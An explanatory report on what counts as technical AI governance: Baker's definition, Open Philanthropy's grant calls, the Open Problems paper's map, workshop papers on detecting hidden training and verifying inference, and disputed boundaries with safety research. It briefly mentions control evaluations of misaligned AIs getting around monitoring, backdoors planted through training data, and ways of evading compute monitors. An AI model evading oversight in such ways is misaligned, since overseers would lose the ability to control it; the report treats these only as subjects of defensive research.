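# What Counts as Technical AI Governance: Definitions, Funding Calls and Disputed Boundaries

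## Where the term came from and what its main funder means by it

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tool-building that supports AI governance, meaning the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. These include laws, export controls, company policies, industry standards and treaties. The term "technical AI governance" came into use around 2022, mostly among researchers and funders who worry about severe harm from advanced AI. They broadly agree on what is central to it but differ on what else it includes.

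An American export rule of October 2022 is a good example of a policy that depends on a technical detail. The US Commerce Department wanted to keep China from buying the chips that companies use to train the most capable AI models, so it had to define those chips. It defined them by their processing power, which it calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, and by how fast they can exchange data with other chips. A chip needed an export licence if it scored at least 4,800 on processing power and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second.

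Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for AI training at the time, met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a processing score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with its data link cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The A800's processing score was still 4,992, but because of the slower link it needed no licence.

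The link-speed condition made sense because developers train large models across thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other, so a slow link should hinder training. It seems to have hindered training less than officials expected. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about two thousand H800s, a version of Nvidia's next chip with a similarly slowed link. The department dropped the condition in October 2023, and the A800 then needed a licence.

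Officials had to decide where to set the threshold, but how much a slower link hinders training is an engineering question. Answering it for them is technical AI governance, and so is building a device that proves which country a chip is in. Technical AI safety is, at least in principle, a different activity. It is research that aims to make AI systems themselves safer, for example by changing how developers train them. Training a model to refuse requests for help with weapons is safety work, whether or not the law requires it.

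Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them has the model, so a control on chips does little against a thief who already has the weights. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. A law against releasing models that can help build a biological weapon would need evaluations to determine which models it applied to.

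### Baker's definition of 2022

Mauricio Baker, an AI governance researcher, set out an early definition in 2022. He was writing for people who thought they had to choose between technical work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend) and non-technical work on governance, and he wanted them to notice technical work in governance as well. He gave it two conditions:

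- The work is technical, such as hardware or machine-learning engineering, or it draws heavily on technical expertise.
- It contributes to AI's trajectory mainly by improving the chances that governance interventions succeed.

Baker contrasted the latter condition with two other ways of helping: making progress on technical safety problems, and building up the communities concerned with them. The word "mainly" matters because plenty of engineering helps both a developer who wants a safer model and a regulator who wants to check one. Applying Baker's test means judging which of these routes accounts for most of the benefit, and two people who know the same facts about a project can disagree about that. The condition about technical expertise is much looser. It covers people who never build anything, and Baker intended this, since his list includes grantmakers, managers and advisers.

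At the head of the list he put engineering that makes coordination and regulation enforceable. His reasoning ran as follows. Good outcomes from AI may require governments or companies to coordinate, or to submit to regulation. Neither works unless someone can catch violators and then penalise or stop them. The parties will accept only some methods of doing that, since few governments or firms would let a rival inspect everything they do, and designing acceptable methods takes engineers. Baker's examples included

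- devices on network switches that spot very large training runs,
- counters on chips that track how many computations they have done,
- "dead man's switches" that stop a chip from working without continued authorisation,
- software that searches satellite images for secret data centres, and
- equipment that finds hidden chips by their heat or electromagnetic signature.

He called the devices for chips and network switches speculative but saw a political use for them. If an agency can tell large training runs from small ones, lawmakers can regulate only the large ones. Such a law is far easier to pass than one covering everyone who uses a computer.

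The rest of the list is more mixed. Baker next included information security, because thieves might deploy an unsafe model and developers who fear theft might rush to deploy their own model first. Security within regulators matters too, since companies will more readily share sensitive data with an agency that can protect it. He then listed forecasting, partly because forecasters can supply the numbers that rules need, such as the amount of computation above which a training run should count as risky. He conceded that forecasting usually isn't engineering or classic technical research. He included technical standards because regulations can refer to them, so a safety method written up as a standard can become a legal duty. The last item was funding, managing and advising on all of this work.

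Baker later added four kinds of work that he had missed or underplayed. Two of them, model evaluations and AI control, are now large fields. AI control means systems and practices for overseeing and constraining AI systems that may not be trustworthy. The other two were the forecasting of hardware trends and cooperative AI, which is research on designing AI systems that avoid harmful failures to coordinate. The 2022 original had covered evaluations only as methods for auditing models, one item under software engineering. Two years later, a funder named evaluations among its main examples.

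The field was tiny in 2022. Baker reported one expert's guess that the equivalent of 8 to 15 full-time people worked on it with a focus on especially large-scale risks. The figure is of historical interest only.

### Open Philanthropy's call of 2024

"Technical AI governance" became a funding category in July 2024, in Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, a public call setting out the kinds of projects it would consider. Open Philanthropy, funded mostly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is the largest philanthropic funder of work on AI risk. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025.

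The call listed technical AI governance first among its six subject areas. The others were policy development (government proposals detailed enough for officials to debate and implement), frontier company policy (practices for the companies that build the most advanced models), international AI governance, law, and strategic analysis and threat modelling.

Open Philanthropy described the technical category as two kinds of work. The first is developing and vetting technical mechanisms that "improve the efficacy or feasibility of AI governance interventions", and the second is "answering technical questions that can inform governance decisions". Work on the chip rule could be of either kind. A device that reports a chip's location is a mechanism, and a study of how much a slower link hinders training answers a technical question. Because the first kind includes vetting, someone who only tries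 to break other people's devices also belongs in the category.

The call listed five examples. The first was compute governance, which means governing AI through the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run it, as the export rule does. The next three were model evaluations, technical safety and security standards for AI developers, and cybersecurity for model weights. The last was privacy-preserving transparency, which covers ways to let outsiders check facts about an AI system without revealing secrets or personal data. Baker had treated privacy as a feature that a good monitoring device should have, but the call listed it as a separate line of work.

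Open Philanthropy lists model evaluations under both technical governance and frontier company policy. The latter also includes "red lines" for scaling up models, "if-then commitments" (promises to take a given precaution if a model reaches a given capability), incident reporting and third-party audits. A natural reading is that building the test is technical governance and deciding what a company must do with the result is company policy. Open Philanthropy did not make this distinction itself, and in practice the same small team may do both.

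Baker had counted forecasting as technical governance, with some hesitation, but Open Philanthropy's call placed forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, and how fast it will then progress, under strategic analysis. The call's example projects included *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which measured how the computation used to train leading models had grown. That paper fits "answering technical questions" about as well as it fits strategic analysis. Open Philanthropy did not sort its examples by subject area, so it is unclear which category it had in mind.

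The more interesting omission is enforceable coordination, which was central to Baker's case but does not appear in the text of the technical category. Coordination among states comes under international AI governance, where the wording covers paths to multilateral agreement and nothing technical. The omission should not be overstated, because the technical category's general wording still covers verification devices, which check claims about an AI system or its development without anyone having to trust the party making them. Such a device would improve the "feasibility" of a treaty. But an engineer who read only the five examples would think mostly of regulators and companies, and hardly at all of rival governments.

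These boundaries also mattered less to applicants than they might to a scholar, because an applicant could name several subject areas for one project and Open Philanthropy promised to consider exceptional proposals outside all six. The categories were there to help staff handle many short applications, so they didn't have to be a defensible map of the field. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, an academic paper released as a preprint the same month, attempted to provide one.

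Open Philanthropy did set one binding limit, excluding governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Its examples of such risks were the permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI, AI that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, and technological acceleration fast enough to destabilise institutions and the balance of power. A tool that lets a labour inspector test recruitment software for racial bias would fully fit the description of the technical category but still be ineligible. The restriction reflects the funder's purpose, not the meaning of "technical AI governance", though people who learned the term from the call could easily think it was part of the definition. Critics dispute whether so narrow a focus is wise.

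For a first grant, Open Philanthropy typically preferred to give $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. It set no maximum, but thought smaller projects should ideally get funding elsewhere. Within months, it had more applications than its staff could handle. In October 2024 it kept the call open but became more selective, warning that it would reject some proposals it would previously have advanced.

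### The separate call for technical safety

In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, the same funder, opened a call for technical AI safety research, *Request for Proposals* (2025), with about $40 million to spend over five months. The call covered 21 research areas, including finding inputs that make a model misbehave, experiments on whether models fake good behaviour during training, and methods for reading a model's internal activity. Grants ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. If a proposal did not fit, Open Philanthropy referred the applicant to the governance call or to another call on improving evaluations of what models can do.

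Judging by its governance and safety calls, the funder draws the border between the two fields differently from Baker. The safety call included control evaluations, which test whether misaligned AIs could get around the systems that constrain and monitor them, among its favoured topics, whereas Baker had added AI control to technical governance. By then, evaluations more broadly fell under at least four headings: technical governance, company policy, the call on capability evaluations, and several areas of the safety call. The governance call excluded proposals that better fitted another open call on AI, so applicants working on evaluations had to choose between calls.

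| Kind of work | Baker's list | Open Philanthropy's calls, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring devices on chips and in data centres | Yes, listed first | Technical governance, as compute governance |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Technical governance |
| Technical standards | Yes | Technical governance |
| Model evaluations | Added later | Technical governance, company policy, and two separate calls |
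| Forecasting | Yes | Strategic analysis |
| AI control | Added later | Technical safety |
| Cooperative AI | Added later | Not named in the governance or safety call |
| Grantmaking and advising | Yes | Not named as technical governance |

### From open calls to recruiting founders

Coefficient Giving's governance call closed on 25 January 2026, and its wording for the technical category had not changed since 2024. In the updated call, *Request for Proposals*, the funder explained that it wanted to move staff time towards finding and filling critical gaps itself. It still expected its giving on AI governance to grow in 2026 and thought further governance calls likely, but gave no date for them.

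The change makes categories such as "technical AI governance" less important. In an open call, applicants read a list of categories and decide where they belong. Under proactive grantmaking, staff first decide what is missing and then look for someone to build it. Late in 2025 the funder's governance team gave some examples of gaps it wanted to fill. Several fit the old technical category: software that would let a company develop and run its most advanced models entirely inside protected computing environments, router software that detects and blocks attempts to smuggle out model weights, and technologies for verifying international AI treaties. Others, such as policy advice in neglected countries, belong to other categories. The 2024 examples had not included treaty verification.

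The public side of this approach is Project Tailwind, a call for founders of new AI safety initiatives that Coefficient Giving opened in September 2026. Its *Build something important* lists ideas for initiatives and explains that a grantmaker has endorsed each one and wants to fund it, though founders may also propose their own. The grants are much larger than those of 2024. According to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they start at $200,000 to $2 million for developing an idea and run to $200 million or more for established teams. The restriction to catastrophic risk is now stricter, since the funder automatically filters out submissions that do not directly concern such risk.

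The heading is now "AI safety", but much of what the project's staff describe would have counted as governance in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares AI with aviation, medicine and finance, where specialised bodies already guard against serious failures. These bodies certify aircraft, investigate accidents, oversee medical trials, track outbreaks, audit accounts and insure bank deposits. They inspect and certify, and mostly don't design aircraft or drugs themselves. An organisation that built the tests for an AI certifier would fit the old technical category, but one that offered the equivalent of deposit insurance probably would not. Coefficient Giving is particularly keen on founders who have built complex hardware or security-critical systems, or who have worked in auditing and assurance, which are roughly the skills Baker was asking for.

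### How much money

The main funder, Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. For comparison, Open Philanthropy guessed in 2024 that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic AI risk came to less than $200 million a year.

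These totals cover what Coefficient Giving calls "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". It gave no separate figure for technical AI governance and did not say whether the totals include grants from its governance programme. The totals probably include some technical governance work, since security work presumably includes some protection of model weights, which the 2024 call had put under technical governance.

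The large grants that Coefficient Giving singled out show why a separate figure for technical governance would be hard to produce. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which is technical safety by any definition. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a laboratory known for work on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and the trends behind it. Baker's extended list includes both control and forecasting in technical governance, so nearly $140 million of this money would count. But in 2024 and 2025 the funder classed control as safety and forecasting as strategic analysis. Under that classification, the sum could shrink to the part of Epoch's funding that goes to answering technical questions for policymakers.

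### Two other funders

Other funders support such work without dividing it up in the same way. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists hardware-level controls on AI among his priorities, alongside data-centre certification, speed limits and liability laws.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, devoted a whole call to one family of techniques. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, now closed, offered between $2 million and $10 million in total for changes to AI chips, or to the software on them, that make it easier to verify how owners use the chips. One priority relates directly to the export rule. A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers at known locations. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds or less, the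 chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further away. A more serious attack is to steal the chip's secret key so that another machine near the server can answer in its place, and Longview wanted researchers to test for this.

Longview Philanthropy was also more explicit than Open Philanthropy about coordination between states. It listed verifying an agreement between the United States and China to avoid an AI arms race as one use for these mechanisms, and it acknowledged their limits. An ordinary company that isn't looking for ways to cheat can be checked without special hardware. A hostile state that doesn't care about being caught will probably defeat any device in its possession. The mechanisms are most useful against parties in between, which would cheat if they could do so unnoticed. For these parties, a device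 only needs to make tampering risky enough to deter them.

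## How the Open Problems paper maps the field

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), led by Anka Reuel of Stanford and Ben Bucknall of Oxford, covers 38 problem areas and offers 101 example research questions. Reuel, Bucknall and their colleagues wanted engineers and scientists with no policy background to be able to look up a problem and start work on it, so they needed firmer categories than a funder does.

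"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. "AI governance" has its broad meaning of how people make and enforce decisions about AI. Much of that is a matter of politics, economics, law or philosophy, and technical AI governance is the rest. Unlike Baker's definition, this one doesn't require that a project help mainly through governance.

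Such work can help in three ways, which Reuel and colleagues call identifying, informing and enhancing:

- It can identify where governance needs to step in. Researchers who track advances in AI video generation can better predict the risk from deepfakes, and so make the case for a response.
- It can inform a choice between policies. A government might make developers register or make them disclose information, and it might set rules in advance or judge cases afterwards. Which option works best can depend on technical details.
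- It can enhance the options available. Outside auditors often have only "black-box" access to a model, meaning that they can send it inputs and read its outputs but can't look inside. Better methods for testing models under that restriction would make outside audits more thorough and safety rules easier to enforce.

Open Philanthropy's two kinds of technical work, answering questions and building mechanisms, roughly match the categories of informing and enhancing in "Open Problems". "Open Problems" adds a third category, identifying, which includes research done before anyone has proposed a policy.

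### Six capacities and four targets

The map has two axes. A capacity is something that a governing body, or anyone else with a stake in AI, needs to be able to do. There are six:

- assessment, or evaluating AI systems and their wider effects on society
- access, or letting outsiders examine systems and obtain relevant data without an unacceptable cost to privacy
- verification, or checking claims about how a developer built a system, what it can do and how safe it is
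- security, or protecting the parts of a system from unauthorised access, use or tampering
- operationalization, or turning principles, laws and policy goals into concrete technical procedures and standards
- ecosystem monitoring, or following how the development, use and effects of AI are changing

A target is the part of an AI system to which someone applies a capacity. The four targets are data, compute (chips and other hardware), models and algorithms, and deployment, which covers systems in real use and their outputs and effects. Reuel and colleagues considered adding companies' internal processes but left them out because the problems there are mostly not technical.

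Assessment, access, verification and security each apply to all four targets, which gives sixteen cells. The table below lists the problem areas in each cell, with their names shortened.

| | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Finding problematic data; tools for analysing huge datasets; tracing behaviour to data | Defining which chips and clusters matter; classifying workloads | Reliable tests; efficient tests; tests of AI agents | Measuring effects on society |
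| Access | Private access to datasets; keeping test data out of training | Computing resources for researchers | Outside access to models | Access to user logs |
| Verification | Proving what data a model learned from | Chip location; workloads | Model properties; changing systems; proof of training | Verifiable audits; detecting AI-generated content |
| Security | Preventing extraction of training data | Hardware security; anti-tamper devices; limits on chip use | Preventing theft; shared control; removing learned information | Detecting attacks; models that resist modification; controls on dangerous capabilities |

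Operationalization and ecosystem monitoring apply to all the targets, so they have no cells of their own. Together they account for six of the 38 problem areas.

Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. Trying to find out what data a model was trained on is assessment, whereas checking a developer's claim that it trained the model on a dataset it has provided is verification.

### What is in the cells

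The problems are more specific than their headings. One, under assessment of data, is how to clean up a public dataset that includes illegal or harmful images. LAION-5B, a large dataset used to train image generators, contains the web addresses and descriptions of images, not the images themselves. If its maintainers delete the addresses of the harmful images, anyone can find those addresses by comparing the old and new versions. Hiding the deletions would prevent this but would also weaken the public change logs that let outsiders see how developers handle data.

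Assessment of compute includes determining which specifications make a chip suitable for training AI, which the American chip rule depends on. Reuel and colleagues cite the A800 as an example of what happens when a rule gets those specifications wrong.

A basic difficulty in assessing models is that a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't easily show that it lacks one. When a test finds nothing, the model may be incapable, or the testers may not have found the right prompt. They can't try every prompt, because with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are roughly 10^94 possible inputs just 20 tokens long, far more than the estimated number of particles in the observable universe.

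One problem is access. Outside testers would learn more if they could look inside a model, but developers worry that deeper access would help people steal or misuse it. The worry has some basis, since researchers have inferred one of a commercial model's internal dimensions from the scores it assigned to possible next words, though how much practical danger this poses is unclear. An open problem is therefore to establish what auditors can learn, and what developers risk, at each level of access between black-box and complete. Companies also often replace a model without notice, which prevents anyone from repeating earlier tests, and this may matter as much in practice.

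Under verification of data, Reuel and colleagues discuss a protocol that Choi and colleagues proposed in 2023 for proving which dataset a model was trained on. The protocol can miss small additions of harmful data, including data that plants a hidden "backdoor" in the model. It also requires the developer to show the verifier the training data, weights and code, which most companies would refuse to do.

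Security covers shared control of a model as well as protection against theft. Several governments or companies might want to build a model together on the condition that none of them can run it alone. They could split the weights between them, or encrypt the model so that using it requires everyone's key. Few people have studied splitting weights for this purpose, and even the best encryption methods make a model run about a hundred times slower.

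The problems under operationalization are closer to the drafting of rules. Many rules use the amount of computation used to train a model as a proxy for its risk, but a smaller model with well-targeted training can outperform a larger one. Developers also now train a model in several stages and use other models to prepare its data, and it is unclear how much of that computation should count. Another problem is how to withdraw a flawed model without crippling the services that depend on it.

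Ecosystem monitoring includes measuring trends and predicting future developments, so forecasting, which Open Philanthropy had moved to strategic analysis, counts as technical governance again. It also includes supply chains and environmental impacts, which were not examples in Baker's list or the 2024 call. A typical open problem concerns databases of AI accidents. Existing databases rely on news reports, so they probably miss many incidents. They also rarely record which safeguards were in place, which an investigator would need to know.

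### How they drew up the map

Reuel and colleagues first searched two academic databases for papers whose titles or abstracts combined "technical" with terms for AI and for governance or regulation, and found none. The research evidently existed, since their paper cites hundreds of relevant works, but hardly anyone was calling it technical AI governance. They then searched for work on AI governance in general and compared what regulators wanted to do with what current technology allowed.

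The Open Problems team gave an initial list of capacities and problems to five experts to criticise. The list had only one axis, and in response to the criticism the team added a second, targets, adapted from earlier work. More than 30 researchers and practitioners, including the paper's authors, then took part in interviews and focus groups. Finally, the team checked the result against earlier classifications of AI risks and governance problems and concluded that it had a place for every major challenge with a possible technical component.

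This procedure makes it unlikely that the map omits anything people in the field consider obvious. It can't show that the categories are right, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth to test them against. They also say that the capacities can overlap and don't cover the whole field, and claim only to have captured the most important clusters. A project can therefore belong in two cells, and one that fits no cell may still be part of the field.

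They do exclude some things outright:

- technical work that directly improves the performance, safety or robustness of AI systems, or deals with related ethical concerns
- the use of AI by governments and the public sector
- the use of AI as a defence against harms that AI causes

A footnote to the definition makes an exception to the first exclusion for such improvements when they support governance. The boundary therefore depends on what a technique is for, and people dispute how well that works.

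The paper has 33 authors, including Baker and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but in the journal version, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) state that only the two lead authors necessarily endorse the whole paper. Baker's co-authorship therefore doesn't mean that Baker has given up the 2022 definition.

### The workshops

Bucknall, Soder and colleagues (2025) organised the first *Workshop on Technical AI Governance* in Vancouver on 19 July 2025, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the main academic conferences on AI. According to interface, the European think tank where co-organiser Lisa Soder works, the workshop aimed to discuss the technical infrastructure that oversight needs, such as ways to monitor what models can do, support reliable outside audits, detect problematic training data and halt dangerous AI activities.

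The second workshop took place in Seoul in July 2026. In *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, Soder and Wei defined the field in almost the same words as the Open Problems paper and named evaluations, safeguards and access controls as examples. They justified holding it again by pointing out that the field had no consistent venue of its own. The shared definition is weak evidence of wider agreement because four of the eight organisers in 2025, including Soder, had also co-written the Open Problems paper.

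Six of the 2026 papers came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international agreement to restrict AI training. Two of them deal with data centres that might secretly train models while claiming only to run existing ones (inference).

### Detecting training from a chip's power use

The Open Problems paper lists, among its example questions on assessment of compute, whether anyone can reliably tell training from inference and from non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tried to make these distinctions using nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings reveal nothing about the content of the model or its data, and collecting them once a second doesn't slow the chip.

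They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop part to the B200, which is made for data centres. Of these, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 included physics simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier made of 400 decision trees correctly identified whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. An operator could adjust the threshold to reduce false alarms, but would then miss more training.

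A rule-breaker would disguise the training, so Rahman and Tajdari acted as both attacker and defender for five rounds. In each round they devised new disguises and then retrained the classifier to catch them. Some early disguises worked nearly every time against a classifier that hadn't been trained on any. After retraining, it caught every kind it had been trained on. In a harder test, they trained it on all but one family of disguises and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was about 95% when the attacker didn't know how the classifier worked. When the attacker had studied its inner workings, it caught only 43% to 87% of the disguised training.

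The defender will probably do fairly well because training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same text. Both involve processing the text, but training also involves working out how to adjust the model's weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing. An evader can spread the energy use over a longer time or mix in other work, but that makes training slower and more expensive.

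All these results assume that nobody has falsified the readings. The owner of a data centre controls its software and could forge them. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them before sending them to the verifier, and confirms that the monitoring program is genuine. Building such hardware is an open problem under security of compute, so a good answer in one cell is of limited use until somebody solves a problem in another. Rahman and Tajdari's largest test machines also had only eight chips, whereas developers train leading models on many thousands.

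### Checking a computation by repeating it

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), which won the workshop's best paper award, addresses verification of compute. An inspector could pick some of the answers a data centre operator says its model produced, run the same inputs through the same model, and check whether the results match.

When inspectors rerun a computation, the results often don't match the originals exactly, because of rounding. A chip keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. AI chips divide long sums among many parallel units, and the order of addition varies with the hardware and software. If inspectors accept approximate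 matches, a cheat can use the leeway to hide messages in the model's outputs or to fit in unreported work.

Cankaya found that most of this variation isn't random. Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the type of chip, the software, the format of the weights, the division of work between chips and the batch size (how many requests the chips process together) stayed the same. The exceptions were some compressed models, whose software added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Most of these conditions rarely change while a model is running, so the data centre's main extra task is to record one whole number at each step, the batch size.

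The inspector doesn't need the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In one test of the model's attention blocks, which relate the words of a text to each other, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real chip.

Imitating a chip is slow, but an inspector only needs to check a sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector checks *k* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With one false record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance. Cankaya estimates that running these checks every day would take at least about 30 server processors, which is very little compared with the data centre itself.

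That 96% holds only if the false records are scattered. Cankaya's 3,200 checks consist of 50 batches of 64 records, and a cheat could instead falsify a few whole batches. If one batch in a thousand were false, checking 50 would find a false one only about 5% of the time, though the odds would improve with further inspections. An inspector could counter this by drawing records from many more batches, but reproducing a record requires knowing the conditions under which its batch ran.

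The method also covers only inference on Nvidia chips so far. Training is harder to reproduce because more of its software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, though some leading developers already prefer alternatives. The imitation program doesn't yet handle "mixture-of-experts" models, which include most leading models and use only some of their weights for each word. Cankaya expects the program to extend to them without any new kind of arithmetic.

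### Papers that fit less well

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the institute's other four workshop papers, two of which clearly fit on the map. Cankaya and four co-authors propose a device that would record fingerprints of all the data entering or leaving a data centre, which is verification of compute. Rahman studies whether developers could escape monitoring by spreading training over many small clusters, a question that the Open Problems paper lists under assessment of compute. Rahman finds that a developer with less than $4 billion of hardware, in clusters too small to trigger monitoring, could exceed 10^26 operations, the highest threshold in any current regulation.

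The remaining two papers are harder to place. Aaron Scher examines more than 20 ways to verify that a country is obeying restrictions on AI research, from automated review of training code to international search warrants. This is clearly verification, but inspectors would be checking the activity of researchers, which is not one of the four targets. Scher's easiest option, protecting whistleblowers, needs no technical research. Peter Barnett analyses how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait too long, for example because chips have spread too widely. Ecosystem monitoring is probably the nearest heading, though much of the paper is what Open Philanthropy would have called strategic analysis. The workshop accepted both papers, so its idea of technical AI governance is somewhat wider than the sixteen cells.

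## Where the boundaries are disputed

The table below applies the three definitions to six kinds of work. The verdicts are this report's own interpretations, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| Kind of work | Baker | Open Philanthropy, 2024 | Reuel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing whether a model can help build a biological weapon | Yes. Baker later added model evaluations to the list. | Yes. Model evaluations are a named example. | Yes. This is assessment of models. |
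| Building a model that resists harmful modification | Unclear. It counts only if most of the benefit comes through rules, such as rules on releasing weights. | Probably. It could make such rules more workable, but the call doesn't name it. | Yes. It is a listed problem under security. |
| Alignment training | No. This is progress on a technical safety problem. | No. It improves the model, not a governance measure. | No. It directly improves safety. |
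| Forecasting computing trends | Yes. Baker listed forecasting and later added hardware trends. | Partly. Forecasts of AI progress are strategic analysis, but a study of trends can answer a policymaker's technical question. | Yes. This is ecosystem monitoring. |
| Detecting copyrighted text in training data | Probably. It helps to enforce a law, though Baker had larger risks in mind. | It fits the description but is ineligible, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk. | Yes. It is a listed problem under assessment of data. |
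| Briefing a legislator's staff | Yes, if it takes technical expertise. Baker listed advising. | Perhaps. Explaining how chips work answers a technical question, but helping to write a bill is policy development. | Only the analysis behind it. The definition covers analysis and tools, not advice as such. |

All three definitions include the weapons test and exclude alignment training. They differ on the briefing because Baker was describing jobs people could do, while Reuel and colleagues were describing research. The other differences come from longer-running disputes about safety research and which harms matter.

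### Technical safety

Reuel and colleagues exclude work that directly improves the safety of AI systems, except where it supports governance (footnote 4). They also concede that their security chapter is close to AI safety, and that many of its problems would fit under either heading.

Models that resist modification are a good test of the footnote. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, and a small amount of harmful data is often enough to turn it to malicious use. Researchers are trying to make such training prohibitively expensive while still letting people customise the model for harmless purposes. Suppose that two teams write identical code for this, one for a developer that doesn't want criminals to misuse its model and the other for a regulator deciding whether to let developers publish weights at all. Because the footnote bases the boundary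 on purpose, the regulator's team is clearly doing technical AI governance, while the developer's team may only be doing safety research, even though their code is the same.

Reuel and colleagues compare technical AI governance to regulatory technology, which helps banks follow financial rules and helps supervisors oversee the banks. People still find that category useful, even though a program that flags strange payments could serve either a bank's compliance office or its fraud department.

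The bigger problem is that the footnote would let almost any safety method count as technical AI governance once someone proposed making it compulsory. Reuel and colleagues say that technical work can support governance by helping developers comply with a requirement, among other ways. If a law required models to refuse requests for help with weapons, better refusal training would help developers comply, so alignment training would count after all.

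In practice, Reuel and colleagues are more selective, though not very consistently. They exclude methods that make a model itself robust to malicious prompts and focus on detecting such prompts while the model is running, because they consider detection relevant to governance. But they include methods that make a model robust to malicious retraining. Purpose alone doesn't explain this difference, since a regulator could require either kind of robustness.

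Benchmarks raise the same difficulty. The organisers of the EurIPS Workshop on Private AI Governance, planned for Copenhagen in December 2025, wanted tools that insurers, certifiers and buyers could use to oversee AI companies. Their examples included HarmBench, a standard set of tests for how reliably a model refuses harmful requests. Developers can also use these tests to train models to refuse such requests more reliably.

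Baker's requirement that work help "mainly" through governance is stricter. A fairly simple way to apply it is to ask how much of a project's value would remain if nobody ever made a rule about AI. A device that proves a chip's location would lose nearly all its value, while alignment training would keep most of it. Resistance to modification is somewhere in between, since a careful developer might want it anyway. The test doesn't settle every case, but it stops the mere possibility of regulation from making all safety research count as governance.

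Some researchers don't separate governance from technical work on models. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, attributes current failures to treating governance as an afterthought instead of a design principle. On that view, making a model more reliable is part of governing it.

The boundaries funders draw can be confusing. Through its call *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which ran until April 2025, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for harder tests, better testing methods and better access for outside testers. It described this as governance work in the title but ran the call separately from its general call on AI governance.

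### Sociotechnical approaches

A different criticism comes from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use and are affected by computer systems. Feng, Pang and colleagues, in *Sociotechnical AI Governance*, proposed a one-day workshop for CHI 2025, the field's main conference, in Yokohama. They called the technical approach valuable but "by no means sufficient on its own". A sociotechnical approach treats the technology and the people around it, with their organisations, working habits and cultures, as one system. Feng and colleagues are not hostile to technical AI governance, and even take their definition of AI governance word for word from the Open Problems paper. They set out four challenges:

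- **Anticipating:** which risks should governance deal with first, and how can researchers find them?
- **Identifying:** where should the effort go, who should lead it, and how can a wide range of people be represented?
- **Designing:** which processes and tools would work in practice?
- **Evaluating:** how can anyone tell whether a governance measure has succeeded, in the short and the long term?

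The first and third overlap with the Open Problems map, which includes clarifying risks and designing many kinds of tools, but not the question of who should lead. Feng and colleagues use "evaluating" to mean testing the rule, whereas in technical AI governance it usually means testing a model.

Reuel and colleagues had already replied to this kind of criticism. They focus on technical work as a means of carrying out governance, and they regard sociotechnical research as complementary. They also warn against techno-solutionism, meaning reliance on technical fixes alone for complex social problems that often depend on values. In a policy brief attached to the paper, they call this approach "unlikely to succeed". Such fixes can escape democratic oversight and create new problems that need fixing. They write that solving every problem in their paper would not solve AI governance, because some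 questions are mainly non-technical, such as how to include the countries that AI affects in international decisions.

So both sides agree that technical work is not enough, but they may disagree about whether anyone can do the technical part separately and add the social part later. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this doesn't work for safety. (AUC is a common score for how well a model performs.) They draw on decades of research into disasters such as Chernobyl, Bhopal and the Challenger space shuttle. That research treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers and their incentives. An accident can happen even when every component works as specified.

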